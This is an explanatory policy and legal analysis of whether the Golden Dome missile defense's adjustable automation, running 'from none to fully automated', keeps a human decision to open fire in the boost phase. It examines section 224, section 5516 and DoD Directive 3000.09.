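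Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. It is operator-supervised if a person can step in and stop it, which corresponds to a human on the loop. Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to tell apart in missile defense. If software proposes an interceptor for each warhead and the crew approves the plan, the crew has arguably selected the targets. If the software needs no approval after activation, the weapon is autonomous even if a crew is watching.

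Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, as long as the weapons do not select humans as targets. The exemption covers the kind of automatic defense that ships and air defense units had used for decades. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

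A boost-phase defense of the United States does not fit these exemptions well, because it would protect a continent by attacking rockets near their launch sites. If it chose its own targets after a commander activated it, the Pentagon would probably have to put it through the senior review. The deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need.

The directive also covers the ability to stop a defense that has started firing, which Congress left out of section 224. It calls for clear procedures to turn a weapon's functions on and off. It also requires tests to show that the weapon works as intended, and training for the people who use it.

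The directive is looser than section 224 on the decision to open fire. It calls for an appropriate amount of judgment, which could include judgment officials exercised months earlier when they wrote the rules of engagement. In section 224, Congress called for an affirmative decision by someone with appropriate authority. If the Pentagon approved a boost-phase system that fired by itself under a standing order, the system could satisfy the directive and still violate section 224.

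## 2025–2026: Golden Dome and adjustable automation

On January 27, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a defense of the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and required it to include interceptors in orbit. The program became Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs it, has described a control system whose operators could choose how much to automate, from nothing to everything. Congress wrote section 224 of the 1987 defense act for systems that either always need a human decision to open fire or never do, but Golden Dome's operators could switch their system from one kind to the other.

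### What the Pentagon plans to put in orbit

The Space Force wants a large constellation of interceptors in low orbit that could hit ballistic missiles in the boost and midcourse phases and hypersonic weapons while they glide. In late 2025 and early 2026 it signed 20 prototype agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion in all, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*. The companies include Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, SpaceX and Anduril.

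Golden Dome contractors are working on three kinds of space-based interceptor, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026). One would hit missiles inside the atmosphere shortly after launch, another would hit them a little later in space, and a third would hit them in midcourse. The first kind would remove one advantage of fast-burn boosters, which finish burning before they reach space. It would not give anyone more time to decide whether to fire, because the missile's engines would still stop after a minute or so.

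The companies pay for much of the work themselves and compete for prizes at four tests, which the Space Force calls gates. They must present a design and test its components, then build a version that can go into space, then prove that it works there, and finally prove that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. All 12 had passed the first gate by August 11, 2026. That gate included moving data from sensors to interceptors, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Flight tests begin in 2027, and each team that passes the second gate will receive $126 million.

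The full connection between the interceptors and the people who control them is therefore tested last. That order makes sense for hardware, but designers need to know early whether the system requires a human decision, because that affects how many satellites the defense needs and how fast the rockets must be. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official in charge of command and control, made a similar point about SDI in 1984.

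The Space Force has promised to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028, but its plan for the competition scheduled actual interceptions for June 2029. Guetlein has not asked for production. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reports that he told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the Pentagon had other options and would not build orbiting interceptors if they proved too expensive to deploy in large numbers. Trump's order had treated orbiting interceptors as a requirement.

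Funding is also uncertain. Congress gave the interceptors $5.6 billion in July 2025. In November 2026, Senate appropriators drafted a bill with $9.4 billion of the $17.1 billion the administration had sought for Golden Dome through a separate budget measure (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). The Republican-led committee thought that relying on such measures "threatens" the program's success (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). That week, Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said the program was still advancing on money from the previous fiscal year (Minadeo, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

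Aviation Week found that the $1.39 billion requested for "space-based interceptors" in fiscal 2027 would go to radio equipment for a data network in space. An order to fire or to stop firing has to reach the satellites over a network of this kind.

### Satellites and seconds

An interceptor in low orbit is above the horizon of any one launch site for about seven to ten minutes at a time, so most of a constellation is out of reach when a missile launches (Breaking Defense, *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*). Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute calculated that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth (Scoles 2026, *How Golden Dome’s space-based missile interceptors would work*). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that countering ten intercontinental missiles launched almost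 together would take about 7,800 satellites. It did not expect that constellation to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

The two estimates are closer than they look. Harrison's constellation needs 950 interceptors to keep one within reach of a missile, so one shot at each of ten missiles would take about 9,500. The budget office's number is nearly a fifth lower, which could reflect faster interceptors or orbits that favor particular launch areas.

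The geometry used for SDI can be used to estimate roughly how many more interceptors a pause for a human decision would require. If one in every 950 evenly spread interceptors is within reach, each covers a circle about 410 km in radius. At 6 km/s, a ten-second pause shortens that radius by 60 km, so Harrison's constellation would need about 2,600 interceptors instead of 1,900 to keep two within reach. The same pause would raise the budget office's total from 7,800 satellites to about 10,300, if the 7,800 provide one shot per missile. If the analysts already allowed for a pause, their totals include the extra satellites.

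In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to carry out Trump's whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over about ten years, and he has said that outside estimates are not based on the system he is building. That may be true, but David Mosher, who directs the budget office's national security analysis, said the Pentagon refused the office's requests for briefings. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the cheaper design saves money partly by not allowing time for a person to decide whether to fire.

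### From none to fully automated

Guetlein described the control system at a missile defense conference in Huntsville, Alabama, on August 11, 2026. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reports that he wants artificial intelligence to combine data from many sensors, pick the best weapon for each threat, direct the engagement and assess the damage. He said the program would let "the warfighter" choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated." He expected to want more automation as a fight became more dynamic, because events would move faster than people could.

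On September 14 he said the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and could become more automated as the threat accelerated. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes both remarks and compares the arrangement to a slider.

"100% human-in-the-loop" could mean that a person approves a shot at each missile, or that a person approves one plan for all of them. The difference is large in the boost phase. Suppose that ten missiles rise together, that detection and tracking take 60 seconds, and that interceptors fly at 6 km/s. An officer needs 15 seconds to accept that the attack is real. At the most manual setting, the officer then takes five seconds to approve a shot at each missile in turn. The table shows how much of the constellation would still be within reach:

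| Setting | Satellites within reach, 240 s burn | Satellites within reach, 180 s burn |
|---|---|---|
| Already fully automated when the missiles rise | 100% | 100% |
| One order covers all ten missiles | 84% | 77% |
| Separate approvals, average of the ten missiles | 59% | 43% |
| Separate approvals, last missile | 41% | 21% |

With separate approvals, the officer could get through at most 33 slow-burning missiles, or 21 faster-burning ones, before the nearest satellite was too late to intercept the next. That would not work against hundreds of missiles. But the single order takes 15 seconds whether ten missiles are rising or a thousand. As with SDI, a large attack is therefore a reason to automate the choice of targets but not the release.

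Supporters of automation often fail to distinguish between the two. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes an attendee who said the program needed AI because it now faced dozens or hundreds of missiles from Russia or China, instead of a handful from North Korea or Iran. Pentagon slides at the event mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" without explaining it. Sherman's *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argued that command and control for such attacks had to be fully autonomous and make decisions without human input.

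Porter pointed to the timelines, and she may be right about a fast-burn booster, since a 15-second decision would use most of the 20 seconds that an 80-second burn leaves. Against the missiles in the table, the same decision reduces the constellation's coverage by 16 to 23 percent, which a better-funded program could make up for with more satellites. The case for removing the person depends on which missiles Golden Dome has to stop, and officials have given different answers.

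In December 2024, in the U.S. Code's *National missile defense policy*, Congress made it US policy to rely on nuclear deterrence against larger and more sophisticated attacks from near-peer countries. A month later, Trump asked for a defense against those countries too. A defense that followed the 2024 policy would face small attacks, which leave the most room for a person to decide whether to fire.

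Cost gives officials another reason to automate. Holmes said in early 2026 that greater autonomy would make the system cheaper to sustain because it would need fewer people. She described AI as presenting options to decision-makers, which keeps a person in the loop. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the 12 companies, wanted to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut the crew from a dozen to two. Two people can approve a single order as fast as twelve can, but they would be less likely to notice that something was wrong and would have nobody to telephone the radar stations while they watched the screen.

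### Who moves the setting

Guetlein's public remarks do not make clear whether "the warfighter" is a four-star commander or the crew on duty. Joint Task Force-Gold, a unit of about 100 people under Northern Command, is preparing Golden Dome for operations from a headquarters in Colorado, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. Northern Command's commander probably already has the authority to fire the interceptors in Alaska, so "the warfighter" could plausibly mean that commander or a subordinate in the task force. Gopalaswamy and Dant objected that Guetlein had described a slider without deciding who moves it or who judges that the threat has accelerated.

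On September 17, 2026, Guetlein said that Golden Dome's first stage, due by 2028, would defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland." A decapitation strike is a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off before they can respond. It would probably come while the automation control was at its peacetime setting, and it would target the most senior people who could change that setting. If only the president or the secretary of defense could raise the level of automation, the arrangement might fail against an attack the first stage is meant to stop.

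Delegating the authority to fire solves that problem without automating the decision. An officer in Colorado could hold that authority, as air defense commanders did under Eisenhower's 1956 instructions.

The first stage will also give that officer more time than a boost-phase defense would. Guetlein said this stage would rely on systems the military already has. Defense Daily suggested that it might consist of the interceptors in Alaska plus Patriot and THAAD batteries, which attack missiles near the end of their flight, with extra protection for Washington and Strategic Command. Orbiting interceptors, if the Pentagon buys them, would come later. The adjustable control may therefore be used for some years with weapons that section 224 does not cover, and crews may get used to its automatic settings before it controls a boost-phase weapon.

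### What would count as a reason to move it

Guetlein's condition is that the threat accelerates. An officer could judge this before any launch, from intelligence and the political situation. That would be a more finely graded version of Abrahamson's plan for SDI. It would have the same weakness against a surprise attack, which the first stage of Golden Dome is supposed to stop.

The officer, or a computer, could instead set the level of automation by the number of missiles on the display, since more missiles mean more work. This rule would work badly when the display is wrong. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip made the Strategic Air Command's display jump from two missiles to 200. The rule would have moved the system toward full automation just as the human officers were becoming suspicious. The simulated attack that appeared on live screens in November 1979 would have had the same effect.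 Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of 1983 showed only five missiles and might have stayed below the threshold for more automation. The rule would therefore keep a person in charge during small false alarms but not large ones.

Better sensors and error checks make that kind of fault less likely today. They do not change which way the rule pushes.

Gopalaswamy and Dant asked what would happen once an adversary learned what moves the slider. An attacker who knew the threshold could launch slightly fewer missiles and face a defense still waiting for individual approvals. It could also launch cheap rockets to push the system into its automatic setting and watch how it chose its targets. Keeping the threshold secret would help, though an enemy could work out some of it by watching the defense in exercises.

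A hacker who could raise the automation setting would not need to forge an order to fire, because the computers would fire on their own when the next rocket launched. Joint Task Force-Gold planned to have initial cyber protection, including tools that detect anomalies, in place by the end of 2026.

### When choosing the setting is the decision to fire

An officer who selects full automation after the sensors report a launch has in effect authorized the defense to fire. That decision requires the same evidence and takes as long as an order to fire, so adjustable automation saves time only if someone selects full automation before the launch or software does so without waiting for a person.

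Changing the automation setting before an attack amounts to the early release considered for SDI, in which the officer has hours to think but must trust the computers to judge correctly later. Letting software change the setting removes the human decision, even if the system was at "100% human-in-the-loop" a few seconds earlier. A promise about the peacetime setting therefore does little to ensure human control unless it also covers how the system leaves that setting.

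The design makes the most sense after the shooting has started. An officer could approve the first interceptors in person and then, as more missiles appeared, let the computers assign the rest. This use fits Guetlein's description of a fight that becomes too dynamic for people. The control could also easily be built so that no setting lets the defense fire its first shot without a person's approval. Guetlein did not say whether "fully automated" includes the first shot.

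Other officers' remarks about speed leave less room for such a stop. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, wants to replace isolated systems that depend on decisions at human speed with an automated network that can respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. The summary of his remarks doesn't make clear whether the network would pass data in milliseconds, which would be compatible with a 15-second human decision, or fire in milliseconds, which would not.

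### Rules written in advance

Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome and work in the industry that would build it, argue that "machine speed" is a policy that people have to settle before anyone fields an interceptor. In a large attack, several interceptors could reach each of hundreds of missiles. Some of the apparent launches might be decoys or debris, and nobody could decide about each shot in time. The two want rules for the machines in orbit written and rehearsed long before anyone needs them.

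Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of incoming rockets. A radar detection can set off its sirens within seconds with no person involved, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches. The stakes are less comparable than the method. A false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes, but a false shot at a rising rocket could destroy another country's spacecraft.

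The rehearsals would also be harder to copy. Golden Dome's computers could run during real launches with their weapons disabled, but that would test the rules against ordinary rockets and a few missile tests a month, not against an attack.

In all three of their examples of failure, the sensors worked and something went wrong afterward. In December 2023 drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights, and nobody at the base had the authority to act. In January 2024 a drone that arrived as a friendly drone was returning killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a post in Jordan. In the Red Sea, warships shot down cheap Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much. Automation would have helped least at Langley, where the problem was a lack of legal authority. At Tower 22 an automatic defense might have saved the soldiers, or it might have shot down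 a friendly drone on another day, and written rules would have had to deal with both possibilities.

Gopalaswamy and Dant also found that the contracts announced so far cover interceptors, satellites and launches, but that none visibly covers developing or testing the rule that connects a sensor to a weapon. Some of this work may be classified. But if they are right, companies are designing weapons for a decision process that does not yet exist, and no company has a reason to develop one at its own expense.

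For a boost-phase defense, their advice leaves open the hardest choice, which is whether rules written in advance should govern a person's decision to release the defense or replace that decision. Rules of the first kind could state who may release the defense, what that person must see first and how long the release lasts. Under the second kind, computers would fire whenever the conditions were met. Officials could adopt the first kind now, but section 224 probably prohibits the second.

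### Whether section 224 still applies

The sentence Congress enacted in 1987 still appears in the government's February 2025 compilation of the act. Section 224 also appears in the notes to section 4205 of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces. In the August 2025 copy of Title 10, the editors summarize the provision in the past tense, saying it "prohibited" support for such systems.

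The editors summarize section 224 in the past tense, but that does not mean that Congress repealed it. They summarize section 223 the same way, and they say so when Congress has repealed a provision. In December 2024 Congress repealed a dozen of the missile defense provisions in those notes, but not this one. One of the dozen is easy to confuse with it because it was also called section 224, but that provision came from the 2002 defense act and concerned reports on flight tests.

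Congress has not overridden the rule indirectly either, at least not in the laws that those notes cover. In December 2017 it directed the Missile Defense Agency to develop a layer of space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase defense, if it received the money. The agency can obey both that instruction and section 224 by building a defense that needs a human decision to open fire. The text of section 224 applies to any federal agency and any strategic defense in the boost or post-boost phase, and does not mention SDI. The section's heading does refer to SDI, so a government lawyer might argue that the rule ended with that program in 1993.

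Both publications predate the fiscal 2026 defense act, so they would not reflect a repeal in that act. The fiscal 2027 bill was still pending on November 9, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats* (2026). Unless the fiscal 2026 act repealed it, section 224 binds Golden Dome's developers.

The section bars work on a system that *would permit* a boost-phase defense to open fire by itself, so a control that runs "from none to fully automated" could break the law even if nobody ever selected the top setting. The Pentagon's best answer is that an officer who selects full automation has made the affirmative decision. This is convincing if the officer does it in response to launches under way. It is much weaker if the setting stays in place for weeks, and it fails if software changes the setting.

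### Section 5516 and the person who decides

Under section 5516 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibition on Privatized or Subscription-based Missile Defense Intercept Capabilities*, only federal officers, federal employees and members of the armed services may decide to target a threat, authorize a launch or engage. The section also requires the armed forces to own and operate any missile defense that physically intercepts its targets, and it bars the Pentagon from paying for interceptions by subscription or by the shot.

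The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on privatized or subscription-based missile defense intercept capabilities* covers "targeting, launch authorization, and engagement of airborne or spaceborne threats" in every phase of flight. Read literally, it could bar computers from choosing targets, because a computer is not a federal officer. That reading would outlaw much of what missile defenses have done for decades, including the automatic modes of the Navy's Aegis ships. The title and the rest of the section are about private companies, so Congress more likely meant to exclude contractors than computers from the decision.

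The section still matters for automation, because a Booz Allen or SpaceX employee could not sit at the console and raise the setting. A Canadian officer on duty at NORAD apparently could not authorize an interception either. But contractors will write much of the software, and a threshold in a program can determine which rockets the defense attacks. To comply with the section, federal officials would have to understand and adopt those thresholds themselves rather than accept whatever the company delivers. For other reasons, Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend a related safeguard, that no single company own the part of the system that makes these choices.

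Section 5516 applies to "kinetic" defenses, a term that normally means weapons that destroy by collision or explosion. The second stage of Golden Dome, due by 2035, may include lasers, which Section 5516 probably would not cover. Section 224 covers any "damaging or lethal fire," including fire from lasers.

The table applies both provisions to a boost-phase defense with orbiting interceptors:

| How the defense opens fire | Section 224 | Section 5516 |
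|---|---|---|
| A military officer approves each shot, or gives one order for all | Allowed | Allowed |
| An officer selects full automation after launches appear | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| An officer selects full automation hours before any launch | Unsettled | Probably allowed |
| Software raises the setting as missiles multiply, before anyone has approved a shot | Prohibited | Unclear, since nobody decides |
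| A contractor's employee selects the setting | Doubtful | Prohibited |

The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 would probably apply to the fully automated setting, even if crews nearly always used a less automated one. The deputy secretary can waive that review but cannot waive a statute.

Guetlein told the Huntsville conference that there should be "no seams" between Patriot, THAAD, Aegis and the other layers, because the whole defense has to work as one system. Congress allows a commander who is a federal official to choose full automation for terminal and midcourse defenses, but it requires a human decision to open fire in the boost phase. If one control governs everything, an officer who automates the defense of Washington against incoming warheads could also free the interceptors over Russia or China to fire on the next rocket they detect. Engineers would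 have to make an exception to Guetlein's goal and build a separate release for the boost-phase weapons.

Outsiders cannot tell whether they are doing so. Guetlein has shown the architecture to more than 350 firms, but only in classified briefings, and said he could not begin talking to Congress about it until September 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. He argues that secrecy protects the defense from adversaries, which is a fair reason to hide the thresholds but a weaker one to hide whether a person has to approve the first shot.
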